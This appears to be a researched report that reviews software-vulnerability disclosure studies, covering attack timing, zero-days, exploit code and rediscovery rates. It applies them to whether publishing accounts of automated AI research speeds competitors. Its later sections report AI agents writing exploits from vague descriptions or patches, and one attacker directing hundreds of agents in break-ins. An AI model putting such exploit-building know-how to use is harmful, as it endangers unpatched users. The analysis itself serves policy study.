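*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013) used far more data. It examined alerts raised during 2006 and 2007 by intrusion detection systems at 960 clients of an American security company. These systems watch network traffic and raise an alert when it matches a known signature. The paper compared 532 flaws that had appeared in a public forum such as Bugtraq with 669 that had gone only through coordinated disclosure by CERT or a similar body, which typically waits no more than 45 to 180 days for a patch.

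Attacks through a new flaw usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new targets. Ransbotham and Mitra described this with an S-shaped curve,

N(t) = P / (1 + e^(−(Rt − D))),

where N(t) is the number of firms attacked by day t, P is the number attacked in the end, R is the speed of the spread and D sets the delay. The curve reaches half its final height when Rt equals D. On the fitted curves, attacks through immediately disclosed flaws spread about 12 days sooner than attacks through the others, and they reached slightly more firms.

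The 12-day figure is rough. When Ransbotham and Mitra added the method of disclosure to their model, the share of variation that the fitted curve explained fell from 31.7 to 29.5 percent. Adding a variable cannot make the best-fitting curve fit worse, so their program probably stopped before it had found the best fit. Several other estimates also changed a great deal between the two versions, which is another sign that the fit was unstable.

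Ransbotham and Mitra separately estimated the risk that a firm would suffer its first attack through a given flaw on a given day. This estimate does not depend on the curve but is consistent with it. They reported that immediate disclosure raised the risk by 49.7 percent, but 0.497 is the raw coefficient from their model. Since e^0.497 is about 1.64, the increase was about 64 percent.

But immediate disclosure was also associated with a slightly lower volume of attacks, about 3.6 percent fewer alerts per flaw at each firm. Ransbotham and Mitra attributed this to security companies hurrying to protect their clients once a flaw is public, for example by filtering suspicious traffic before a patch exists. Attackers, they reasoned, then try many firms quickly, find some of them protected and move on. The explanation is plausible, but the effect is small, and the researchers claimed only limited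 support for it.

Every firm in the sample paid a security company to watch its network. Ransbotham and Mitra thought attackers might turn to less protected targets, so attacks could fall for these clients and rise elsewhere. They also noted that urgent work on one flaw can take staff away from other flaws. Their alert data don't measure either effect.

Ransbotham and Mitra may also have misclassified some flaws. They counted a flaw as immediately disclosed if it ever appeared in a public forum, even if CERT had received it first. They expected such errors to understate the effect by blurring the contrast between the two groups. But the errors could also exaggerate it, because people are more likely to discuss a flaw in public if attackers are already using it.

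In a later article, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham again found that full disclosure made attacks spread sooner and reach more firms, and that it raised the risk of a first attack. This time, however, the total volume of attacks was the same for both kinds of disclosure. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, they wrote that attacks on fully disclosed flaws started sooner but also ended sooner. They inferred that full disclosure speeds up countermeasures as well as attacks.

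The article is not an independent confirmation, since it used alerts from the same number of firms over the same two years. The small fall in volume may have disappeared because the method changed. The earlier work used a two-stage model that first estimates whether a flaw attracts any attacks. According to Bhattacharya, who summarised the article for a university course, the later analysis used a Poisson model, a standard tool for counts. If a 3.6 percent fall depends on the choice of model, the safest reading is that disclosure made little difference to attack volume among these firms.

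Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when many flaws came out at once. They suggested that attackers may choose busy periods, when security staff have to divide their attention.

One kind of secrecy did seem to reduce the number of attacks. Some security companies buy flaws from their finders, tell the software's maker, and use the information to protect their own customers before the public hears of it. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2012) examined two years of alerts and found that flaws sold this way led to fewer attacks, which also spread less. An earlier version (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) found that attackers were just as likely to exploit these flaws eventually, but did so later and produced fewer alerts.

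This is evidence against a general rule that disclosure changes only when attacks happen. But buyers choose which flaws to pay for, and a purchase gives some users early protection as well as keeping attackers uninformed. The lower volume of attacks could come from the type of flaw or from the early protection, so it does not show how much secrecy alone reduces attacks.

### Flaws that attackers used before publication

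In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) studied zero-day attacks, which use a flaw before anyone has published it. Both worked at Symantec, an antivirus company that had recorded, with its customers' consent, which program files appeared on 11 million Windows computers, including files not yet known to be harmful. Once Symantec learned that a file used a particular flaw, the researchers could check when that file had first appeared. If it had appeared before the flaw was published, they had found a zero-day attack.

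Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws, published between 2008 and 2011, that had been attacked before publication. Eleven of them had not previously been known as zero-days. The attacks began between 19 days and 30 months before publication. The researchers reported an average of 312 days, but the start and publication dates in their table give an average of about 360. Both averages are probably too low, because the records began only in February 2008 and may miss earlier attacks on the first flaws.

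For 15 of the 18 flaws, attacks had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers before publication. After publication, according to Bilge and Dumitras, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of different malicious files by a factor of 183 to 85,000. They thought attackers were copying exploits that had already worked and building them into other malicious software.

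The range for attacks compares two different counts. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious program files before a flaw was published, and detections by antivirus software afterwards. The download records leave out attacks hidden in documents, such as PDF files, which antivirus software could detect once Symantec had written a signature. The detection records began only in December 2009, so they miss the first weeks or months after publication for most of the ten flaws published in 2008 and 2009.

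A change in measuring method could easily produce an apparent doubling in attacks, but it is much less likely to explain a rise of several thousand times, especially as the number of malicious files rose too. Bilge and Dumitras therefore give good evidence that attacks on some zero-day flaws multiplied after publication, but poor evidence of the typical size of the increase. They also chose flaws that attackers already knew how to exploit, so their results may not apply to flaws that attackers first learn about from a publication.

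Attackers can react to a publication before it happens. In 2011 somebody broke into the security company RSA using a flaw that was about to become public. Bilge and Dumitras report that the attackers sent the same exploit file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before disclosure, apparently to use it as much as possible. Comparing attacks just before and just after publication would understate the effect, because it would include these early attacks in the normal level.

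The Symantec records also cover flaws that were not zero-days. Exploits turned up within 30 days of publication for 42 percent of the flaws that attackers used in malicious files. Like the honeypot averages, this figure leaves out flaws that nobody attacked.

### Time to exploit in 2025 and 2026

The most quoted figure today comes from Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins. Kutscher (2026) estimated in *M-Trends 2026* that the mean time to exploit was −7 days in 2025. Mandiant measures from the release of a patch, not from publication, so on average attackers were using a flaw a week before users could fix it. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the 2018 average as 63 days. Security Boulevard's *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative* (2026) reports that the average fell below zero in 2024, and cites two other security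 companies' figures as confirmation.

| Who publishes it | What it measures | Newest figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandiant | Mean time from patch release to first known exploitation | −7 days in 2025 |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Number of zero-day flaws used in attacks | 90 in 2025, 48 percent of them in business technology |
| CrowdStrike | Change in the number of flaws exploited before publication | Up 42 percent, in its 2026 report |

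The mean fell from 63 days to −7, but it combines zero-days with flaws that attackers first used after the patch, so the fall doesn't show that attackers now react to publication almost instantly. Suppose attackers use ten flaws in a year, seven of them 20 days before the patch and three 20 days after. The mean is −8 days. If the next year is the same except for three more zero-days, also used 20 days before the patch, the mean falls to about −11 days, although attackers are no quicker at exploiting a flaw after its patch.

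Zero-days are common enough to have this effect. Breaker Rolfe (2024), in *Google Mandiant*, reports that 70 percent of the exploited flaws in Mandiant's data for 2023 were zero-days. The counts from CrowdStrike and Google confirm that attackers use many unpublished flaws, but they don't measure how fast attackers respond to a published one. Publication can't have caused an attack that came before it, so the negative mean is weak evidence of how much harm publication does.

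Publication can still matter after a zero-day attack, because other attackers may not have had the exploit. In 2025, attackers could break into Microsoft's SharePoint server software by combining two flaws. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups used the main flaw before Microsoft had patched it, and three more did so after the patches came out in late July. The later groups may have learned of the flaw from the patches or the news coverage, or may already have been preparing. The mean time to exploit is based only on the first attack on each flaw, so it doesn't reflect how many groups attack later.

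For automated AI research, the equivalent of that mean would be the date when the first company used a method. We may learn little from that date about when the second and third companies start using it, and publication is more likely to affect those later dates.

### Why attacks are hard to count

Attacks are easier to detect once a flaw is public, because security companies then write signatures for it. Ransbotham and Mitra found that the risk of a logged first attack was nearly three times as high for flaws that had a signature at the time of disclosure. They suggested that signatures give attackers useful information. A simpler explanation is that an intrusion detection system can't log an attack it doesn't recognise. If full disclosure also leads to earlier signatures, some attacks that seem to start earlier in their data may only have been detected earlier.

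This problem affects Arora and colleagues' honeypot data less because the honeypots stored all the traffic, so the researchers could search it later with signatures that hadn't existed when the attacks happened. This may be one reason their more careful estimates of the effect of publication are so small, although a sample with 44 attacked flaws could also miss a large effect.

Finders also choose how to disclose a flaw. They may report it privately if they think it is dangerous, or post it at once if they have lost patience with the maker. If the most dangerous flaws are reported privately, comparing them with flaws posted at once will understate the effect of publication. The comparison will overstate the effect if finders go public mainly when they see attacks under way.

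Ransbotham and Mitra controlled for recorded differences such as the type of flaw, its possible damage and how hard it was to exploit. Their two groups were similar in some of these respects, with about half the flaws in each being easy to exploit. But their listed controls do not include how many people used the software, which greatly affects its value as a target.

Averages are also unstable because attacks are rare. Attackers used 13 percent of the flaws in the honeypot study, and Ransbotham and Mitra fitted their curves to 333 of their 1,201 flaws. Even among the 18 zero-days that Bilge and Dumitras found, the two used by the Conficker and Stuxnet worms accounted for about 99 percent of the computers reached before publication. If a study had missed both, zero-day attacks would have looked like a minor problem.

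The effects of publishing explanations of automated AI research may be equally uneven. Most explanations probably change nothing, but one useful detail could save a competitor months. The average effect could be small even if a few publications matter a great deal, and it would then be a poor guide to any particular one.

### Earlier attacks and more attacks

Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks multiplied after publication, whereas Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure left the total number of attacks unchanged. Both results can be right, because Bilge and Dumitras compared the same flaws before and after publication, while Mitra and Ransbotham compared flaws published at once with flaws published after a delay. Mitra and Ransbotham's result suggests that publishing now rather than weeks or months later makes attacks happen sooner without adding to them. Since both groups of flaws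 eventually became public, it does not show how many attacks there would have been if nobody had ever published.

The harm from software attacks depends largely on how many computers attackers break into, so users are not much worse off if the same attacks start and stop two weeks sooner. A software company may therefore be reassured if disclosure makes attacks earlier but not more numerous. For automated AI research, the question is how soon the frontier reaches a given point, so a change in timing is the effect at issue.

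AI research also has no equivalent of the earlier patches that offset attackers' earlier start in the software result. Suppose early publication lets attackers use a flaw from day 18 to day 118 instead of from day 30 to day 130. They still have 100 days of use, because defenders also fix the flaw 12 days sooner. But if early publication leads an AI company to adopt a better research method on day 18 rather than day 30, no patch ends its use of the method, so it gains 12 days of faster work.

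For a rough sense of scale, a 12-day shift across a whole field corresponds to about q × r × h in the formula for days saved through knowledge. That product is the head start averaged over everyone, including those who already knew the method or would never use it. If the method makes research 5 percent faster, the frontier gains 0.05 × 12, or 0.6 of a day. The match is loose because Ransbotham and Mitra counted the firms under attack, not the attackers.

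The true shift for AI research could be shorter or longer than 12 days. It could be shorter because an attacker can run a published script the same afternoon, while an AI company may need months to reorganise its staff and computing around a new method, and might find the method itself in that time. It could be longer because the alternative to immediate publication in the software comparison was usually publication within about six months. That comparison is fair for a newspaper column explaining something other journalists would soon have explained, but poor for the figures that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, because the head start from publishing those would last until a rival worked out the same things or learned them some other way.

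## Notices, descriptions, patches and working code: how much the detail matters

Whoever publishes a flaw also decides how much to reveal. A notice names only the affected product, while a technical description explains the flaw. A patch reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new, and an exploit lets people use the flaw without understanding it. Researchers know much more about the effects of exploit code than about the effects of notices. Since 2025, AI systems have made it much cheaper to turn a description or a patch into an exploit.

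### Notices without technical detail

On July 29, 2025, Google's Project Zero began a trial called Reporting Transparency. Within about a week of reporting a flaw to a software maker, the team now publishes the maker's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires. The team does not say how the flaw works or how serious it is.

Willis (2025), who announced the trial for Project Zero, explained that a fix often has to pass through several companies. A chip maker may repair its driver, but phone owners stay exposed until phone makers include the repaired driver in an update. With an early notice, phone makers know to ask about the fix, and outsiders can track how long it takes to reach users. Willis called a notice "an alert, not a blueprint", and expected more public attention to unfixed flaws but denied that this attention would help attackers.

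In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure on software makers but objected that a notice that leaves out how serious a flaw is could cause needless panic, and that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader of his blog replied that half the flaws listed at the time were in Google's own products.

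The trial was still running in November 2026, and so far there is little sign that notices have made fixes faster. For flaws reported in 2025, the fix times in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* have a median of 75 days. The list for 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, had 57 fixed flaws by November 3, with a median of 42 days. But a recently reported flaw can only be among the fixed ones if the product's maker fixed it quickly. If we count only flaws reported at least 90 days before that date, and include the six that were overdue and still unfixed, the median for 2026 is about 70 days. Five of those six were in Google's own Android or Pixel products. The two years also cover different products, and neither list goes back to before the trial.

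The lists also have a column for the date when the fix first reached a user's device. Willis most wanted to shorten the delay before this date, but the date is unknown for 46 of the 57 fixed flaws in the 2026 list.

Neither list records attacks, so the trial can't show whether notices help attackers. They could help a little by showing where to look. Of the 44 flaws still within their deadline on November 3, 33 were in Apple software, mostly in code that reads images. This is close to Bostrom's attention hazard. An attacker already knew that such code can have flaws, but now also knows that a skilled team has found many there. How much that helps depends on how much work it takes to find the flaws again.

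An incident in August 2026 suggests that attackers may now need very little detail. The programmer Anil Madhavapeddy published a fix for a flaw in a web library, and Willison (2026) reports that automated probes for the same flaw reached his website within about ten minutes. Madhavapeddy then tested how little information an AI agent needed to write an exploit. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, Claude Fable refused the task, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an exploit in under a minute from a vague description. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that a mere rumour of a security issue now seems to be enough.

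This was one flaw, of a common and well-understood type. Even a vague description of it contains more information than a Project Zero notice, which doesn't mention the type of flaw. The probes came after the fix was public, so they are evidence about patches, not rumours. Still, the incident weakens the assurance Willis gave a year earlier, which depends on a hint being of little use without technical detail.

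### How often a description leads to an exploit

Before AI agents could write exploits, most published descriptions of flaws led to no public exploit code. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, followed 75,807 flaws over six years and found that about 4.1 percent had public exploit code within a year of publication. When code did appear, the median delay was two days, but a minority of exploits came so late that the mean was 91 days.

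Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Public exploit code existed for 6.5 percent of them, sensors recorded attacks on 3.7 percent, and 1.3 percent had both. So about one in five flaws with public code had a recorded attack, and about two thirds of the attacked flaws had no known public code. Attackers can exploit some of those without special code, by typing the right text into a web form. For others, they must have written or bought an exploit privately.

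In *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams explain why attackers ignore so many published flaws. They assume that a new exploit takes effort to build and that the old one still works on every unpatched computer. An attacker who wants many victims should then keep using the old exploit until enough people have patched to make a new one worth the effort. That effort is the fixed cost C₀ from Arora and colleagues' model, applied to the decision to replace a working exploit.

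Allodi and colleagues tested this on records from Symantec's antivirus software on more than a million computers. They checked whether successive attacks on the same computer used the same flaw. The second attack was more likely to use a new flaw only when the two were more than two years apart. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20 percent still used the same exploit.

The model also predicts that attackers will rarely build two exploits for the same version of a program, since one is enough. The researchers found one clear exception, a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7. The public exploit code for the second flaw was essentially the code for the first with different variable names, so it took almost no work to build. One pair is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that attackers will use more flaws if exploits become easier to build. The records also come from people who ran antivirus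 software and mostly concern mass attacks. A spy agency that wants to enter one particular computer may be willing to pay for a new exploit.

### Whether published code causes attacks

Among the attacked flaws in Volume 7, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much recorded attack activity as those without it, spread across six times as many organisations. Attacks came an average of 98 days earlier when the code appeared before the patch than when it appeared after. In the previous edition, Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020), attackers were ahead of defenders for 12 of 15 months when code came before the patch, and for about nine of 15 overall.

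The estimated shift of 98 days is unstable. It was 47 days in the previous edition, and Cyentia and Kenna warn that it grows with the length of the period they examine.

Flaws with published exploit code may also be attacked more often for reasons other than the code. Programmers write exploits for flaws in popular software that give an attacker a lot of control, and attackers prefer the same flaws. Some programmers also publish code because attacks have already begun. Either could produce a large difference in attacks between flaws with and without published code, even if publishing it had no effect.

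Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security wrote that they had ruled out every other explanation for the earlier attacks, but they tested only two. The first was that early code makes people patch sooner. Organisations instead took longer, averaging 63 days to fix flaws whose code came before the patch and 53 days when the patch came first. The second was that early code helps security companies detect attacks sooner, so that attacks only seem to start earlier. But detection signatures came out more slowly when code preceded the patch, and less than 0.2 percent of all recorded attack activity fell on the first day a signature was in use, so there was no flood of previously undetected attacks. Both results weaken the case that early code helps defenders, but neither rules out the possibility that people write early code for the most attractive flaws.

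The analysts repeated the comparison using only flaws that let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's computer, one of the types most useful to attackers. If differences in type explained the gap, it should have shrunk, but it grew from nearly 15 times to nearly 30. The software's popularity could still explain much of the gap. Kenna, which commissioned the research, sells a service that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, so it had an interest in finding that early exploit code is dangerous.

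The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a free service that estimates the chance of an attack on each known flaw in the next 30 days, shows a similar pattern. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, which uses 1,477 facts about each flaw. Published exploit code affected the predictions more than any other class of facts. Of the flaws with a ready-made exploit in Metasploit, a popular security-testing toolkit, 60.5 percent had recorded attack activity in December 2022, compared with about 4 percent of all flaws. But only 14.9 percent of the flaws with such activity had a Metasploit exploit.

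The strongest single predictor of attacks was the number of references in a flaw's public record, such as links to advisories and articles. That number partly measures how much people have written about a flaw, so attention and attacks go together even where no code is involved. Like the other factors, it predicts attacks without necessarily causing them. A serious flaw in popular software will attract articles, exploit code and attackers all at once.

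The sensors' reliance on signatures may also exaggerate the link, because public code makes signatures easier to write. Jacobs and colleagues couldn't tell criminals from researchers testing the same code, though they thought researchers accounted for little of the activity. The weights come from the system's third version and reflect attackers' habits before AI agents could write exploits cheaply. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a fifth version in June 2026.

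Published code probably causes some additional attacks, because it reduces the work of attacking, and Allodi and colleagues found that attackers avoid that work when they can. But the figure of 15 times is much more likely to overstate the effect than to understate it, because it also reflects every other difference between the two groups of flaws. No study in this group compared the same flaw with and without public code.

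### AI systems that write exploits

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Daniel Kang and colleagues tested AI agents on 15 published flaws, with and without the public descriptions. With the descriptions, GPT-4 succeeded on 87 percent of the flaws, while GPT-3.5 and the open models succeeded on none, a result cited in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). Without the descriptions, GPT-4 succeeded on only 7 percent. The sample was small, but this is a cleaner comparison than anything in the attack records, because the flaws and the agent stayed the same and only the amount of detail changed.

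Later tests show that agents improved unevenly. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested the three best of 20 agents on 80 real flaws. The agents did well on flaws in simple software libraries but consistently failed on services with several connected parts and a login. They also did poorly when information was incomplete.

By 2026, agents could use a patch to reproduce the flaw it fixed. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested them on this task with flaws in Linux. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) used GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, on Firefox fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. In November, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reported Google's account of a system that did the same kind of work with no human involved.

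Criminals have used agents too. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack on print-management software in which one person directed a few hundred agents running on a cheap open model. The article appeared in a newsletter from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and its figures come from the security company GreyNoise.

| What the AI started from | Result | Time or cost |
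| --- | --- | --- |
| A vague description of one flaw (Madhavapeddy) | A working exploit | Under a minute |
| Patches for Linux (*Patch-to-PoC*) | Some flaws reproduced | Average of 19 to 34 minutes and $4.0 to $4.7 per attempt, including failures |
| Firefox fixes not yet sent to users (Lee) | Working exploits for six releases | About $1,000 each |
| Two flaws disclosed four days earlier (Ezra and Zhang) | Break-ins at 395 organisations in 48 countries | Under four hours from starting work to the first break-in |

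The costs are not directly comparable, because reproducing a flaw means showing that it is real, which is usually easier than building a reliable attack, and the Firefox exploits had to work after a single click by the user. But even $1,000 is little compared with the cost of weeks of a specialist's time. Arora and colleagues' suggestion that patches help attackers build exploits is also more plausible now than in 2003, because AI agents make studying every patch affordable for many more people.

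The overall record has changed less than these cases suggest. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 300,000 published flaws from the past decade and found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack, even though the number of disclosures more than doubled in 2026. However, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, September 2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

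These findings may be compatible. A few fast campaigns can do serious damage without moving an average over thousands of flaws. AI also had little time to save on the flaws that people most wanted to exploit, since half of the public exploits in Householder and colleagues' data appeared within about two days. It could have a larger effect on the other 96 percent of flaws, which nobody had thought worth the work of exploiting. But an attacker who still finds enough victims with an old exploit has little reason to build a new one, even for $5. Lbath and colleagues' result is good evidence that cheap exploits don't immediately change what most attackers do, but weaker evidence about the years ahead.

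### From a research paper to working software

If an agent can turn a description of a flaw into an exploit, it may also be able to turn a description of a research method into working code. The difference between explaining a method and releasing its code would then matter less.

The most direct early test is *PaperBench* by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). They asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference by writing their own code, without using the original code. The graders split the work into 8,316 small requirements. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21 percent on average. On three of the papers, people with or working towards doctorates in machine learning scored 41 percent after 48 hours of work, compared with 27 percent for OpenAI's o1 model.

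Those scores are far out of date. Anthropic's models have since become far better at speeding up the company's small training program. That is a different task from reproducing a paper, but both depend on writing and testing machine-learning code, so current agents would probably score much higher on the same papers.

The human scores may be more reliable evidence. Skilled people who had the paper, and extra notes where it was unclear, still met fewer than half the requirements after spending several times as long as two working days. Publishing a method therefore does not necessarily make it usable, even for experts. Authors leave out details that seem obvious to them, and readers have to find them by trial and error.

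Trial and error is also harder in AI research than in hacking. An agent building an exploit can run it against a copy of the software and see within seconds whether it works. An agent testing a new training method has to train a model, which can take hours or weeks and a lot of computing power, so a competitor still needs chips even if agents write its code. A small improvement can also be hard to tell from chance, and a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, as happened with part of Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models.

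The change therefore matters most for explanations that contain a method. An agent can't build anything from a newspaper column's statement that companies use AI to do AI research. But with a detailed account of how a company divides experiments among its agents, a competitor with enough chips might use an agent to get a version running in days, where its engineers once needed weeks. Hints, such as a breakdown of gains by stage of training, may also become more valuable, since Madhavapeddy's agent found a flaw after learning only roughly what it was about.

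In the formula for days saved through knowledge, better agents raise r, the chance that a reader can use a publication. But they can also lower h, the head start, because a competitor's agents might find the same method sooner without the publication. Suppose a method makes research 5 percent faster, a company would otherwise find it 100 days later, and the company has a 30 percent chance of getting it working from a written account. The expected saving is 0.3 × 0.05 × 100, or 1.5 days. If agents double the chance to 60 percent, the saving rises to 3 days. If they also halve the time the company would need to find the method itself, the saving falls back to 1.5 days.

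## How often others already know, and how soon they find out

A company gains nothing from reading what it already knows, and little from reading what it was about to find out. The formula for days saved through knowledge therefore includes q, the chance that a group lacks the item, and h, the head start. Nobody can observe h directly once the item is public, and outsiders can rarely observe q. Security researchers have measured a similar quantity, the rate at which two people working independently find the same software flaw.

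### Flaws found twice

The Heartbleed flaw had been in OpenSSL for years when Neel Mehta of Google and researchers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) tried to find out how common such coincidences are. They collected reports of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in four widely used products. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second party had independently reported it.

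| Product | Years | Flaws | Share with a second finder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone software) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL figure comes from only two flaws and is probably too low. It leaves out Heartbleed because the project's records list only Mehta as its finder. An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for both browsers. Some reports marked as duplicates in Chrome's records were cases where Google's automatic testing system had reported the same flaw twice. The researchers checked the duplicates by hand and removed these.

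In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, RAND Corporation researchers Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied flaws whose finders had kept them secret. They used 2002–2016 records of 207 exploits from a private group of flaw hunters, which they call BUSBY. In a typical year, outsiders found and made public 5.76 percent of the flaws in the stockpile, and in a typical 90 days, 0.87 percent.

Herr and colleagues thought those figures were too low. In their own data, a second finder reported 9.5 percent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 percent of the Android flaws within three months.

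Part of the gap comes from the kind of flaw each study counted. BUSBY wanted flaws it could turn into working exploits, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws, and use different techniques, than people who report what they find. For example, reading code carefully often turns up different flaws from fuzzing, which means feeding a program junk data until it crashes. Some of the flaws that Herr and colleagues counted may be hard to exploit, and several people can find the same flaw by running the same freely available fuzzer. More people also seem to find the less serious flaws. Bugcrowd, a company that helps others pay for reports of flaws, told Herr and colleagues that it received duplicate reports for 16.9 percent of the most serious flaws, but for 28.1 and 25.8 percent of those in the next two grades of severity.

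The studies also covered different lengths of time. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so Herr and colleagues could usually see a second finder only in the weeks or months before the patch. Ablon and Bogart could follow secret flaws for more than a decade, and outsiders found about 40 percent of them over the full 14 years. But they could see only finders who made the flaws public. A spy agency that found a flaw and kept it secret would appear in neither study, so both probably understate how many people know.

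The RAND figures are also low because they are medians. Ablon and Bogart divided the 14 years into equal windows, calculated the share of the stockpile that became public in each, and took the median. If outsiders find nothing in most windows and several flaws in a few, the median doesn't reflect most of the discoveries. With 30-day windows the median was zero, although outsiders eventually found dozens of the flaws.

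### A constant rate of discovery

Ablon and Bogart also estimated how long a flaw stays secret, which gives a fairer comparison. They took 127 exploits with known starting dates and fitted a model in which outsiders find each flaw at a constant yearly rate, ρ. The chance that someone else has found and published the flaw by time t, in years, is then

1 − e^(−ρt),

and the average wait is 1/ρ years. The model gave an average life of 6.9 years, so ρ is 1/6.9, or about 0.145. The chance of discovery is 13.5 percent after one year, 25 percent after two and 52 percent after five.

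So the RAND data behind the well-known figure of 5.76 percent also imply a first-year rate more than twice as high, which is within the range that Herr and colleagues found for Chrome, Firefox and Android. Given the uncertainty in the average life, the first-year rate could be from about 11 to 17 percent. It may be somewhat too high for the stockpile as a whole, because the 127 exploits leave out flaws in products that nobody maintains any more and flaws that vanished when programmers rewrote the code for other reasons. Outsiders had not published either kind, so including them would lower the rate. The two studies still agree much better than their headline figures suggest, and a yearly chance of 10 to 20 percent is a reasonable summary for serious flaws before AI tools became good at finding them.

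In practice, though, the rate falls over time. A quarter of BUSBY's flaws had become public after about a year and a half, when the constant-rate model predicts only a fifth. The slowdown is sharper for Chrome. A second finder reported 6.9 percent of its flaws within a month, and at that rate the total would reach 58 percent in a year, but it reached only 10.2 percent. Some of the slowdown occurs because a flaw stops being counted once it is patched. Flaws also differ in how hard they are to find, so several people find the easy ones almost at once while the hard ones stay hidden. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, a 2023 paper on Chromium and Firefox, measures how hard a flaw is to find by its chance of rediscovery.

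This matters for q and h because it changes how much longer an old secret should last. If every flaw had the same constant rate, a flaw that had stayed secret for three years would be expected to last another 6.9 years, the same as a new one. If flaws differ, the three-year-old secret is probably one of the harder ones to find and should last longer than average. Similarly, competitors will soon reach an obvious next step in research by themselves, but they may keep missing a method they have already missed for a year.

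### Whether AI tools have raised the rate

Many more people can now look for flaws, and they often use the same few AI models. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he writes that earlier AI-written reports described flaws that did not exist, while the newer ones are mostly competent and arrive in large numbers. He attributes the duplicates among the newer reports to several people running the same tools. He gives no duplicate rate, so his account can't be compared with the 2017 figures.

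The total number of discoveries has risen too. Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026 as It Did in 2025* (2026) reported in July that the number of flaws found in popular products was on pace to roughly double. If ρ for secret flaws had also doubled, to 0.29, the chance of discovery in the first year would have risen from 13.5 to 25 percent. But the rate for any particular flaw may have risen by less, because some of the new discoveries are probably flaws that people would never have found without AI.

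Different AI models can find mostly different potential flaws in the same code. In *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, Mitchell (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 the same code, instructions and checking process. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. One was found by all three models, 20 were each found by two, and the other 100 were each found by only one.

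The same numbers can be used to estimate how likely it is that someone else has found the same flaw. The three models made 143 finds, counting an issue once for each model that found it, and 43 of those were shared. So when one model found an issue, there was about a 30 percent chance that at least one of the other two had also found it. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports even less agreement in a different company's comparison.

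Stenberg's duplicates and Echo's low overlap are consistent if people find the same issues mainly when they use the same model. The Echo results that Mitchell reports don't include how often two runs of one model find the same issue, which would test this explanation. The evidence so far makes a higher rate of rediscovery likely in heavily searched software such as curl, but doesn't show how much higher. Repeating Herr and colleagues' count on reports from 2026 would measure the difference.

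The same could happen in AI research. Followers who use the same public models to plan experiments may get similar suggestions and find the same methods, which would shorten h. A leading company that uses its own unreleased model has less reason to expect this overlap.

### What insiders know

No public record of AI research allows a count like Herr and colleagues'. The closest substitute is an estimate from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck's median guess is that seeing a frontier company's private information by working there would be as useful for learning about AI as knowing now everything Buck would otherwise know 2.5 months later.

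Buck reached the number by considering three kinds of information separately, then judging their combined value. The most valuable kind covered how companies train models to behave safely, how well that works, and how managers react to signs of trouble. The abilities of unreleased models ranked second, and algorithms and model designs ranked last. Company employees whom Buck asked gave a similar median answer, but this was not a survey, and Buck would like somebody to run one.

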